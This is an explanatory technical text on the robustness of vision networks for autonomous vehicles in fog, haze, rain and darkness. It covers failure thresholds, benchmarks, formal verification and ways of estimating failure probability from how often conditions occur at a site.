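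Paterson and colleagues suggest that a car with a haze sensor could switch from one network to another as the haze thickens. Whether switching between 3A and 3B is worthwhile depends on how often haze exceeds 0.7, a level that leaves only 30% of the original differences between pixels. If it almost never does, it doesn't matter in practice that the two curves cross.

Results for single classes can be misleading. Both convolutional networks assign a completely blank image to the same class, so they seemed almost immune to haze on that sign. In haze that thick, they would give the same answer for any sign and be right whenever it belonged to that class. A network that always gives one answer gets between 11% and 18% of this test set right, depending on the class, so a curve that levels off in that range at high intensity is not evidence of robustness.

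### Four object detectors in bad weather and light

A classifier assigns one label to a whole image, while an object detector also locates the object. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Pettersen and Zhu, 2026) applies the idea of a threshold to four detectors: YOLOv5s, YOLOv11s, Faster R-CNN and Detectron2. The YOLO models process the image in one pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them, which takes longer.

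Pettersen and Zhu used 100 images, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. For each image and each of seven conditions, a program produced altered versions in intensity steps of 2.5%. The *first failure coefficient* of an image is the lowest intensity at which the detector fails. Its average over all the images is the *average first failure coefficient*, or AFFC. Because nobody knows whether a detector that fails at one intensity can recover at a higher one, they tested the steps in increasing order instead of using a binary search. Steps of this size would have caught the truck's early failure by a haze level of 0.1.

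| Condition | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 70.0% | 61.1% | 59.0% | 54.2% |
| Rain | 62.1% | 40.2% | 39.4% | 40.4% |
| Snow | 36.5% | 15.1% | 19.3% | 12.5% |
| Shadow | 51.2% | 19.5% | 20.2% | 10.4% |
| Sun flare | 84.4% | 52.7% | 50.4% | 54.5% |
| Brightening | 100% | 25.0% | 24.0% | 16.5% |
| Darkening | 98.8% | 90.5% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| Average | 71.9% | 43.5% | 43.0% | 39.6% |

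Faster R-CNN leads in every condition. The size of its overall lead depends partly on weighting the conditions equally, since the largest gap is in brightening. Without brightening, its average would be about 67%, against 47% for YOLOv11s. The newer YOLO model is hardly better than the older one, and is worse in snow and shadow.

Pettersen and Zhu treat 70% fog as the limit above which relying on Faster R-CNN is dangerous. This limit is too high, because 70% is only the average of the thresholds, which have a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. If the thresholds follow a bell curve, half of the images fail below 70%, about one in six below 52%, and one in twenty below 40%. A safe limit would have to come from the low end of this range. Pettersen and Zhu do suggest combining the average with the standard deviation.

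The intensity scales are also uneven. In synthetic rain, the detectors' confidence drops suddenly at about 40% and 60%. In snow, it falls sharply within the first 2.5% and then rises again. Because all four detectors show the same sudden changes, Pettersen and Zhu attribute them to the program that adds the weather. The average thresholds for rain, close to 40% for three detectors and 62% for Faster R-CNN, lie near the two drops. They may therefore reflect the program more than the detectors, though the thresholds of individual images vary too widely to be sure. An assessor would also have to convert the percentages into metres of visibility or millimetres of rain per hour before using them with the cells of an ODD.

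### Wrong compared with what?

Paterson and colleagues count a failure when the output differs from the true label, so a network that misclassifies the clear image has a threshold of zero for that image. Pettersen and Zhu instead compare the output with the detector's own output on the clear image. They count a failure when the predicted class changes or the marked area no longer overlaps enough with the original area. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish the two properties, defining *corruption robustness* by the true label and *perturbation robustness* by agreement with the network's earlier output.

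Comparing the detector's output on an altered image with its output on the original needs no labels, so it works on any dashcam recording. It also separates the effect of the weather from mistakes the detector makes anyway. However, a detector that mistakes a lorry for empty road in both clear air and fog counts as perfectly robust, and one that gives the same answer to every image would score 100%. A detector that corrects its mistake when the image darkens counts as having failed.

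An AFFC therefore cannot be used as the failure rate in a condition, but an assessor who also knows the error rate on clear images can calculate limits on that rate. Suppose a network is wrong on 10% of clear images, and at a certain fog level its output has changed on 30%. The failure rate in that fog is at least 20%, which happens if the changed outputs include all of the original errors and correct them. It is at most 40%, which happens if the changed outputs were all right before and are now wrong, and the original errors remain. The limits are the share of changed outputs minus and plus the error rate on clear images, so they are close together for a network with few errors on clear images.

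A more serious problem for safety is that Pettersen and Zhu recorded only the object that the detector recognised best in each image. A detector could miss a distant pedestrian in light fog but keep its high threshold because it still detects the bus in front. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) shows how much the type of object can matter, which a single curve for "vehicles at night" would largely hide. In that study, detectors trained on clear daytime images performed over 50% worse on buses in rain and snow and over 75% worse at night, but hardly any worse in fog.

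Scoring a network against the true labels becomes a problem at high intensities, because the object may no longer be visible. If an image of a sign has turned completely white, the original label still counts the network's failure to read it as an error, even though no network could. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) met the same problem in *CNS-Bench*, where a generative model could distort an object so much that it no longer belonged to its class. They filtered out such images automatically, and people who checked the result found that about 1% remained. The blank image still matters for a safety assessment, because a car that cannot see the sign has to slow down, whatever the cause.

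### Training on synthetic weather

Pettersen and Zhu also used the AFFC to test whether training on synthetic weather makes a detector more robust. They tested four versions of a YOLOv5s detector that the Oxford Brookes autonomous racing team uses to find the coloured cones beside a track. The original version, which had no training on bad weather, averaged 83.9% over the seven conditions. A version with extra training on synthetic weather averaged 89.6%.

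Most of the gain came from sun flare, where the average threshold rose from 65% to 92.5%, and from brightening, where it rose from 86.7% to 100%. Rain and darkness improved by two to five percentage points, and fog showed no clear pattern. In snow, the original version reached 72.4% and the best retrained version only 69.7%. Two more rounds of training, one with more synthetic images and one with real images of bad conditions, brought no further overall improvement.

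Pettersen and Zhu attribute the decline to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses an ability while it learns something else. This is possible, but with 100 images a difference of under three points could also be chance. The gains also need caution, because the same program created the weather for training and for testing. The detector may have learned what that program's sun flare looks like. For this reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train networks on the corruptions in their benchmark. The improved version was also trained on additional images of orange cones, so the weather training was not the only change.

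### Distance and disagreement among detectors

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measures how far from a stop sign a perception system confidently recognises it, because recognising it at the last moment is too late. A simulated car drives towards the sign at 30 miles per hour in CARLA, a driving simulator, while five detectors process its camera images. At each distance, the program sets any confidence value below 0.20 to zero, then calculates the mean and standard deviation of the five values.

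The car must be able to stop. Vassilev and colleagues calculate the stopping distance in metres as

s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r is the reaction time in seconds and f is the friction between tyres and road. At 48.3 km/h, with a reaction time of one second and dry asphalt (f = 0.75), this gives about 26 metres, and the study used 25.55. The mean confidence has to reach 0.75 before that point and stay there.

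The first set of experiments combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction in front of the sign, which makes 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and more kinds of obstruction. Many scenarios did not impair detection. Among the weather variables, fog and a low sun reduced the detectors' performance most, and performance fell more at greater distances, where the sign fills fewer pixels. The study shows detailed results for YOLOv8, whose predictions varied most when the thickest fog in the first set coincided with darkness.

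In the same set, the position of a parked ambulance that partly hid the sign had a large effect:

| Weather, with the same ambulance | Distance at which mean confidence reached 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Clear day | About 13.5 m |
| Heavy rain at night | About 12.5 m |
| Heavy rain by day | 11–12 m |
| Cloud, rain, fog and darkness | 11–12 m |

Vassilev and colleagues attribute the worst of these cases to combined conditions, but their figures suggest that the ambulance accounts for most of the delay. The car already fails the test by 12 metres on a clear day, and bad weather adds only about two more. Rain at night also made confidence fluctuate. It rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 as the car came closer, and then rose again, which could make a control system start and then stop braking. The study selected these few cases from 2,028 scenarios, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

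The study also kept the 25.55-metre limit in every scenario, including heavy rain. By its own formula, braking on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.25 takes about 51 metres, so a vehicle whose system just passes the test in rain would run past the sign. Rain can both delay recognition and lengthen the braking distance, but a curve of accuracy against rainfall reflects only the delay.

The standard deviation measures how much the detectors disagree, which the study treats as a rough sign of uncertainty. If three detectors have a confidence of 0.9 and two have zero, the mean is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.44. The standard deviation is zero if all five detect the sign with full confidence, but also if all five miss it, so a low value is reassuring only when the mean is high. In one road test, a car approached a stop sign at 25 miles per hour while a person stood partly in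 front of the sign. All five detectors missed it at the stopping distance of 19 metres, and the mean reached 0.75 only at about 13 metres. A mean over five detectors is also better for measuring how difficult a scene is than for assessing the one detector that a car might carry.

### Several conditions at once

Separate curves for fog and darkness do not show how a network performs when both occur, because neither curve includes images with both conditions. Suppose a network misses 1% of pedestrians on a clear day, 20% in daytime fog and 10% on a clear night. Adding the two increases to the 1% gives 29% for a foggy night. But the figure would be 20% if darkness only affected images that fog had already spoiled. It could be close to 100% if fog removes sharp edges, darkness removes colour, and the network needs at least one of the two.

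Under the formulas in *DeepCert*, haze and a contrast change of fixed intensities can either erase an edge or cancel each other out, depending on the colour of the haze. Suppose two neighbouring grey pixels have brightness 0.6 and 0.7, and both changes have intensity 0.5. White haze alone turns the pixels into 0.8 and 0.85, and the contrast change alone turns them into 0.7 and 0.9, so they remain distinguishable in either case. If the light passes through the white haze first and the camera then changes the contrast, both values exceed 1 and become pure white, so an edge between them vanishes. With medium-grey haze (C = 0.5), the haze gives 0.55 and 0.6, and the contrast change restores exactly 0.6 and 0.7.

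The ImageNet-C benchmark stores its images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so its noisy images are also unintentionally compressed. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports that, at the strongest level of random noise, the network's accuracy was 57% on noisy images without compression and 10% on noisy images with it.

In real cameras, such changes often share a cause. In poor light, a camera may use a longer exposure, which blurs moving objects, and a higher sensitivity, which adds noise. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024) criticises common corruption tests for treating blur, contrast and noise as if they never interacted or occurred together. It instead varies the causes, such as lighting and exposure, to produce realistic mixtures of these effects in the image.

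There are soon too many combinations to test them all. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) tested networks trained only on single corruptions against combinations drawn from a set of six. It tested all 30 ordered pairs but had to sample combinations of three to six corruptions, bringing the total to 160. In the NIST study, using ten levels instead of three for each of the five weather variables would have increased the first set from 972 scenarios to 400,000. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that future work use random sampling or a search focused on the areas where the detectors are most sensitive. An assessor can also use the condition distribution to start with the combinations that occur most often at the site.

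### Benchmarks with a few levels of severity

Most public benchmarks offer only a few fixed intensities. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes how later benchmarks for object detection took over the five levels of ImageNet-C. For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's errors at these levels before comparing them with those of the older network, AlexNet. Two invented networks show what the sum conceals:

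| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of network A | 5% | 10% | 15% | 40% | 80% | 150 |
| Errors of network B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 150 |

Networks A and B get the same score, but A is much better for a place with light fog, and B for a place where fog is usually thick.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also propose a relative score, which first subtracts the errors on clear images. ResNet-50, a newer network than AlexNet, misclassified 23.9% of clear images against AlexNet's 43.5%, and its corruption score was also about a quarter better. Its relative score, however, was hardly better and may have been slightly worse. ResNet-50 did better on corrupted images mainly because it was more accurate overall.

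Fixed levels can also be badly spaced. *RESBev* (2026), which tests systems that combine images from several car cameras into a view from above, uses fog densities of 0.3, 1.2 and 1.5. A network that passes at 0.3 and fails at 1.2 could have its threshold anywhere in that fourfold range. The same benchmark darkens images to 85%, 32.5% and 30% of their brightness, so the two darkest levels are almost identical and nothing between 85% and 32.5% is tested. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about videos, has a single setting for each type of corruption. It can show that a model does worse in that particular fog, but not how performance changes as the fog thickens.

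Another option is to draw the intensity at random for each image. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) does this with nearly the same fog formula as *DeepCert*, except that the fog varies across the image. The opacity ranges from 0.4 to 0.8. If the experimenters record each value, they can group the results by opacity and recover part of a curve, but not the part for light fog below 0.4. An average over the whole range is also only representative if every opacity in it is equally common, which is unlikely at any real site.

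*CNS-Bench* comes closer to a continuous scale. Dünkel and colleagues trained an image generator to add 14 changes, including snow, rain, fog and dust, at adjustable strengths. They tested more than 40 classifiers and recorded the strength at which each image first failed. Failures accumulated gradually as snow increased, but when images were changed to a cartoon style, most failures occurred around one strength. For some changes, the classifiers ranked differently at low and high strengths. In one test of a single classifier, accuracy stayed at around 95% up to a strength of 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0, so a benchmark that stopped at 1.5 would have missed the decline, which was largest in fog.

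## Guarantees and probabilities over a whole range of conditions

A network that reads a speed sign correctly at haze levels of 0.3 and 0.4 may still misread it at 0.35. Testing at smaller steps helps, but some levels always remain untested because there are infinitely many between any two. *Formal verification* is an attempt to prove that the network gives the right answer at every level in a range. *Probabilistic robustness* is the probability of a right answer when the level varies at random, so a network can score well even if it fails at a few levels.

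### Haze as a query for a solver

Paterson and colleagues connected *DeepCert* to Marabou, a solver that works out whether a set of equations and inequalities has a solution. For each image, they give it a query that describes a failure:

1. The outputs follow from the inputs by the network's own equations.
2. The haze level e lies between 0 and a chosen maximum p.
3. Every pixel has the value (1 − e)x + eC, where x is the original pixel and C the haze colour.
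4. At least one wrong class scores as high as the right class, or higher.

Since x and C are known numbers, the solver can vary only e. If it finds a solution, it returns a haze level at which the network fails. If the query is *unsatisfiable*, the network does not fail at any haze level between 0 and p, including untested ones. The proof holds for only one image, network and haze formula, so another photograph of the same sign requires a separate proof.

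Marabou works with neurons whose output is made up of straight-line pieces. The most common kind, the ReLU, passes on its weighted sum if this is positive and otherwise gives zero. Take an invented network with two ReLUs, and call the score of the right class minus the highest wrong score its *margin*:

margin = 0.1 − 4 × max(0, e − 0.3) + 8 × max(0, e − 0.35)

At haze levels of 0.3 and 0.4 the margin is 0.1, so tests there find nothing wrong. A solver can instead consider each combination of active and inactive neurons:

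| Haze level | Active neurons | Margin | Network fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 | None | 0.1 | Nowhere |
| 0.3 to 0.35 | First | 1.3 − 4e | From 0.325 |
| Above 0.35 | Both | 4e − 1.5 | Up to 0.375 |

Within each row the margin is a straight line, so simple algebra shows whether it reaches zero. The query is unsatisfiable with p = 0.32, but with p = 0.4 it has solutions, all between 0.325 and 0.375.

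Verification also makes binary search for a threshold safe when each step checks the whole range from zero to p, because a network that fails somewhere below p also fails somewhere below any larger p.

### Proof, testing and pixel norms on 30 signs

Paterson and colleagues ran this procedure on their two smallest traffic-sign networks, 1A and 1B, with 30 images from one class of speed sign. Verification gave the same haze threshold as testing for all 30. This supports testing, but with only 30 images, the two methods could still disagree on up to about 10% of such images, at 95% confidence. In the other experiment, they disagreed on one image of 30, the photograph of the truck.

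They also verified how far an attacker could change every pixel independently before each network failed. For four of the images whose results they published, 1A and 1B have the same pixel threshold:

| Image | Pixel threshold of both networks | Haze threshold of 1A | Haze threshold of 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.764 | 0.713 |
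| 15 | 0.010 | 0.760 | 0.810 |

On image 114, a change of 0.002, about half a brightness step in a 256-level image, is enough to make either network fail. An attacker can change each of the 3,072 colour values in a 32 × 32 image separately, while haze changes them all together through a single number, so there may be a harmful combination of tiny changes that haze never produces.

The published pixel thresholds are all 0.002, 0.006 or 0.010, which suggests that the search could only resolve steps of about 0.004. Two thresholds reported as 0.002 may therefore differ by a large relative amount. Across the published images, higher pixel thresholds tend to go with higher haze thresholds, so the pixel norm gives some information about haze, but not enough to choose between 1A and 1B.

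### Larger networks and looser bounds

The two neurons in the invented network had at most four combinations of active and inactive states, whereas 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰. Solvers can rule out most combinations in bulk, but as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes, the computation needed for an exact answer can grow exponentially with the size of the network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the usual alternative of calculating approximate bounds on the output.

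*Bound propagation* passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer to compute a range that contains every possible output. For haze between 0.40 and 0.44, the first neuron of the invented network lies between 0.10 and 0.14, and the second between 0.05 and 0.09. Combining the first neuron's highest value with the second's lowest gives a lower bound on the margin of 0.1 − 4 × 0.14 + 8 × 0.05 = −0.06, so we can't rule out a failure. The true minimum is 0.1, because the two neurons rise together and can't be at opposite ends of their ranges. If we split the range at 0.42 and repeat the calculation, the lower bounds become 0.02 and 0.10, which proves both halves safe. A lower bound computed this way is never above the true minimum, and splitting the range into narrower pieces brings it closer.

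The annual competition for verification tools gives an idea of the problem sizes that researchers now attempt. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes tasks that include an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of the classifier's tasks change only a single pixel. The object-detection task replaces the main part of a YOLOv2 detector with a much smaller network and uses images of 52 × 52 pixels. The vision transformers, a newer type of image network, have only two or three layers, and their tasks allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255. Outside the competition's time limits, one check can take several days.

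Activation functions are less of a barrier than they were for *DeepCert*. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, also handles smooth functions by enclosing them between straight lines. But the tools can contain errors, so an unsatisfiable result is only as trustworthy as the solver that produced it. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. Rounding can also matter, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, which a computer running the network does not use.

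### Conditions without a simple formula

Haze suits a solver because each pixel's value changes linearly with e. *DeepCert*'s blur doesn't have this property, and the published extension of Marabou covers only haze. Other kinds of weather may have no usable formula.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, avoid the formula by blending two images from the CARLA driving simulator. They take a clear image and, for example, a foggy image from exactly the same position, and define

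x(s) = clear + s × (foggy − clear)

where s runs from 0 to 1. Bound propagation then covers every value of s, in 16 pieces. They used this to check small networks that steer a car by camera at 20 miles per hour. On each of two roads, they trained one network on clear images only and another on clear, fog, night and low sun.

The car has 0.67 metres of room on either side of its lane. They calculate that a steering error of about 0.84° lasting 1.85 seconds would use this up, so they require the average steering deviation along the route to stay below 0.84°. They measure this deviation against the same network's steering on the clear images.

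On the highway, the verdicts for fog, night and low sun matched what happened when the networks drove. This agreement is partly built in, because Ghalan and colleagues chose the 1.85 seconds by looking at when the car began to leave its lane on that road. The other road, an urban arterial, is a better test. Four of the six verdicts matched there, and in the other two the method did not certify a network that drove safely.

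Some of the largest deviations on the arterial occurred between clear conditions and full strength. For the network trained only on clear images, the deviation was 69% of the limit in full fog but 101% at s = 0.41. With a low sun, it was 37% at full strength and 187% at s = 0.60. The network would have passed a check at full strength in both conditions, yet it left its lane on every lap. Ghalan and colleagues attribute these failures to the intermediate strengths, but they have not yet driven the car at those strengths. The car drove the laps at full strength, where the calculated deviation was within the limit, so something else must have caused the failures. The overall verdict was correct, but the steering criterion did not detect the actual cause.

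A blend with s = 0.5 also differs from fog of half the density. If dense fog leaves 1% of a distant car's contrast, fog half as dense leaves 10%, but the blend leaves about 50%. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a physical formula for fog. It produced images fairly similar to the simulator's, but the network reacted to them far more strongly. The researchers left out rain because the simulator draws it with random changes over time, which a blend of two images can't represent.

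A generative network can also produce the altered images and be verified together with the classifier. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes this for weather and similar changes that simple equations often can't describe, and acknowledges that the guarantee is only as good as the generative network. The competition includes a task of this type called "real-world distribution shifts", but the change is a slant applied to handwritten digits.

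Changes in the camera's position are easier to express exactly, at least for flat objects such as signs and road markings. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) derived the formulas and applied them to a network that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. They could certify its answer on 16% of the test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres, and on 1% for rotations of one degree. For traffic-sign networks, they couldn't certify any answers with rotations of up to five degrees or shifts of up to a metre. However, 178 of those checks ran out of time, so this doesn't prove that the networks fail on every image.

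*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) verified driving networks under vertical motion blur and brightness changes of up to 50% in either direction, with each check taking less than a second. Verification is therefore practical for some small networks and some smoothly varying conditions, but no comparable guarantee exists yet for a full-sized object detector in heavy rain.

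### The probability of staying correct

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, a guide to the subject, defines the probabilistic robustness of a network f at an input x as

PR(x) = E[ I( f(x′) = f(x) ) ]

where x′ is a randomly altered version of x, within a set distance of it. The indicator I is 1 if the output stays the same and 0 if it changes, so its average E is the probability that the output stays the same. For an assessor who knows the true label y, it makes sense to replace f(x) with y, so that an error on the clear image also counts. For haze, the random quantity is the level e, and the result depends on the distribution from which e comes.

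Suppose network A is the invented network above, which fails at haze levels between 0.325 and 0.375, and network B fails at every level above 0.4. At one site, all levels from 0 to 0.5 are equally likely. At another, 90% of levels are below 0.3, 8% are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.4, and 2% are above 0.4.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness threshold | 0.325 | 0.4 |
| Failure probability, all levels equally likely | 10% | 20% |
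| Failure probability, mostly light haze | 4% | 2% |

Network B is better by the worst-case measure because it is safe up to a higher level. Network A is more likely to be safe at the first site and B at the second, although the networks themselves are the same at both sites.

### Estimating rare failures

The simplest way to estimate the probability is to draw many altered images at random and count the failures. If a network fails on 100 of 1,000 draws, the estimate is 10%, with a standard error of about one percentage point. Several methods in Zhao's guide use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires no assumptions about the network. It guarantees with 95% confidence that an estimate from 18,445 independent draws is within one percentage point of the true probability. The same number of draws is enough whether the alteration has one variable or a thousand, which is an advantage over a grid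 of test levels.

An estimate with an error of one percentage point is useless if failures must occur no more than once in a million draws. To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million draws without a failure.

*Multilevel splitting*, which Zhao traces to a 2019 paper on neural networks, reduces this number by approaching failure in stages. In one version, the program draws 1,000 altered images and keeps the 100 with the smallest margins. It makes small random changes to these until it has 1,000 again, none with a margin above the largest of the 100, and repeats the selection. If about a tenth of the images fail after five selections, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and the estimate takes far fewer than a million runs.

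This works best if the margin shrinks gradually before a failure. In network A the margin is exactly 0.1 at every haze level up to 0.3, so the results at those levels don't help predict the failures that begin at 0.325. A program that starts with too few samples could completely miss a narrow failure region like this one.

Zhao's table of 15 studies also shows that little of this research concerns operating conditions. Twelve of the studies add random pixel noise to images, and one changes characters in a text. Only two use changes that have a meaning in the scene, such as rotation. An assessor cannot tell from a probability of 99.99% under pixel noise how the network will perform in fog.

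### Uncertainty about the network's weights

In a *Bayesian neural network*, each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value, so training produces a family of plausible networks. We can then ask how likely a network drawn from this family is to be right at every haze level from 0 to p.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the family has three members with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that their haze thresholds for a given image are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The probability that a randomly drawn member is right at every level up to 0.4 is 80%. The remaining 20% reflects epistemic uncertainty about which weights are right, not the share of hazy scenes in which the system will fail, and the haze level is still treated as a worst case. If the system averages the scores of all three members, it may be right at every level up to 0.4, because the first two can outweigh the third.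 An assessor therefore has to know whether the system uses one member or the average.

Real networks have too many weights to list the members. A program can instead take small ranges of weights, use bound propagation to check each range against all permitted inputs, and add up the probabilities of the ranges that pass. The sum is a guaranteed lower limit on the true probability. Researchers have obtained useful limits this way for images with more than 16,000 input values, but they considered general changes to the input, not modelled weather.

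### Which measure suits safety

Zhao treats security, where attackers seek out failures, as a worst-case problem and safety as a probabilistic one. When there is no attacker, Zhao considers it enough to keep the risk below an acceptable level, which need not be zero.

A result from Ghalan and colleagues supports this view. Their method did not certify the arterial network trained on all four conditions for fog or for night, although that network drove safely in both. No single strength of either condition pushed its average deviation over the limit. Certification failed because the method allows the strength to change freely between the 133 positions on the route, and some combinations pushed the steering in the same direction everywhere, taking the average deviation about 20% over the limit. Natural fog is very unlikely to vary in this way.

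The drawback of relying on probability is that someone has to supply the distribution, and the example of networks A and B shows that a different distribution can reverse the ranking. A guarantee up to 0.4 holds regardless of how often each level below 0.4 occurs. Probability can also hide how failures cluster in time. At the site where all levels are equally likely, network A fails at 10% of them, but if the haze settles at 0.35 for an hour, the network can misread the same sign for the whole hour. Zhao mentions measures that average only over the worst cases, such as the worst 5%, which would make such a concentration of failures more visible.

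A guarantee also assumes a maximum level p and a formula or blend to represent the condition. It requires less information about the site than a probability does but is harder to obtain, and not obtaining one doesn't show whether the network fails at one level in a thousand or at half of them.

An assessor can combine a guarantee over a range of conditions with the probability that conditions fall outside it. Suppose a solver proves that a network reads a particular sign image correctly at every haze level up to 0.4, and weather records show that haze exceeds 0.4 between 1% and 5% of the time. The failure probability for that image is then at most 5%, even if the network fails at every level above 0.4. The assessor needs only an upper bound on how often haze exceeds 0.4, not the full distribution of haze levels.

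## Estimating the probability of failure in operation

To estimate how often the network will fail on the varied images a camera delivers, an assessor has to combine the failure rate in each cell with the probability of that cell at the site. A proof about one sign image is not enough for this estimate.

Suppose the network will process N images. If cell i has the probability pᵢ, about pᵢ × N of the images will fall into it. If the network fails on a share rᵢ of those, it will make about pᵢ × rᵢ × N errors in that cell. Adding up the errors from all m cells and dividing by N gives

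failure probability in operation = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₘrₘ

An ordinary accuracy test computes the same sum, except that its weights are the shares of the cells in the test set.

The formula needs a failure rate for every cell that can occur. It also assumes that each cell's rate is the same in use as in the tests, which holds if the network does equally well throughout the cell or if the test images cover the cell in realistic proportions. Finally, the formula assumes that we know the condition distribution.

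### The site with fog and darkness

We can now finish the example of the site where there is fog 10% of the time and it is night 30% of the time. Suppose a tester has run the network on 10,000 images, of which only 100 show fog at night:

| Cell | Failure rate | Test set | Site, fog independent of night | Site, fog gathers at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.5% | 80% | 63% | 68% |
| Clear night | 2% | 15% | 27% | 22% |
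| Foggy day | 6% | 4% | 7% | 2% |
| Foggy night | 20% | 1% | 3% | 8% |
| Failure probability | | 1.14% | 1.88% | 2.50% |

The tester counts 114 errors and reports an error rate of 1.14%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.95% to 1.37%. If fog at the site occurs mostly at night, the network will fail there at more than twice the reported rate, far above the upper limit of that interval. Foggy nights then make up 8% of the images and 64% of the failures.

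If q is the probability of a foggy night, the failure probability at this site is 1.50% + 0.125 × q. The single-variable figures alone allow any q from 0% to 10%, so the failure probability lies between 1.50% and 2.75%. If local experts rule out values of q below 3%, the range narrows to 1.88% to 2.75%.

The factor of 0.125 comes from the four failure rates (20% − 6% − 2% + 0.5% = 12.5%). It measures how much higher the failure rate is on foggy nights than it would be if the effects of fog and darkness added up. If the failure rate on foggy nights were 7.5%, the factor would be zero, and the failure probability would be 1.50% no matter how often fog and night coincide. An assessor therefore needs to know how often two conditions coincide only if their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

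The measured failure rates are also uncertain. The 20% failure rate for foggy nights comes from 20 failures in 100 images, which gives a 95% interval of about 13% to 29%. This uncertainty alone puts the overall failure probability, estimated at 2.50%, between about 2.0% and 3.2%. Another 400 images of foggy nights with the same failure rate would narrow that range to between 2.2% and 2.8%. Another 10,000 images in the old proportions would help less, because only 100 of them would show foggy nights. Without any images of foggy nights, we could say only that the overall failure probability lies between 0.9% and 8.9%.

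A short record of operation also leaves the condition distribution uncertain. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses groups of language models working together, handles this with the *imprecise Dirichlet model*. In effect, the model adds a few imaginary observations to the record, placed to make the estimated failure probability as low or as high as possible. Suppose we have 50 observations from the site: 34 clear days, 11 clear nights, 1 foggy day and 4 foggy nights. With two imaginary observations, the failure probability lies between 2.42% and 3.17%. With 5,000 observations in the same proportions, it lies between 2.50% and 2.51%. These ranges reflect only how little we knew at the start. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, since a site with anything from about 3% to 19% foggy nights could easily produce 4 in 50.

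The result is also an average over the whole site. For a vehicle that drives only at night, clear nights have a weight of 22/30 and foggy nights 8/30, which gives a failure probability of 6.8%. In an example from Wiesbrock, a detector is allowed to miss at most one in 100 million people on a railway track. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and one in 50 million with dark skin, so with equal numbers of both it roughly meets the limit on average. He argues that this is unacceptable and that the detector has to meet the limit for each group.

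### A simulated robot in new conditions

O'Brien and colleagues tested the formula on a simulated robot. Every second, a small neural network moves the robot five inches forwards or backwards along a 50-inch line. The robot should reach a goal within 100 seconds without touching an obstacle that crosses its path. Three variables describe each run: the obstacle's speed, when it starts moving, and the distance to the goal.

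The study distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a *task failure*, the robot does not reach the goal but harms nothing. In a *harmful failure*, it collides with the obstacle, whether or not it reaches the goal. The formula works for each kind separately, and the probabilities of success, task failure and harmful failure add up to 100%.

O'Brien and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations with all three variables spread evenly over their ranges. The robot succeeded in 90.35% of runs, failed at the task in 4.18% and collided in 5.47%. Task failures occurred only when the obstacle moved at 0.8 inches per second or less, because the network had learned to wait for it to pass and the robot then ran out of time. Collisions occurred only when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away. Because the two kinds of failure depend on different conditions, moving the robot to a site with slower obstacles could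 change the rate of task failures without changing the rate of collisions.

They then divided each variable into ten equal ranges, which makes 1,000 cells with about 100 runs each, and predicted the results for four new sets of conditions:

| Conditions | Obstacle speed (inches per second) | Distance to the goal (inches) |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests | Even, 0 to 10 | Even, 0 to 50 |
| Set 1 | Even, 0 to 10 | Even, 0 to 30 |
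| Set 2 | Even, 0 to 10 | Even, 30 to 50 |
| Set 3 | Bell curve around 3 | Even, 30 to 50 |
| Set 4 | Bell curve around 3 | Bell curve around 35 |

Another 100,000 simulations of each set confirmed every prediction to within two percentage points.

The collision rates for Sets 1 and 2 were easy to predict. Set 1 leaves out all the distances at which collisions occurred, so the formula predicts none. Set 2 covers the two-fifths of the original runs that contained all the collisions, so the rate rises to 5.47% / 0.4, or about 13.7%. The boundaries at 30 inches match the cell boundaries, and the conditions within each cell are spread as evenly as before.

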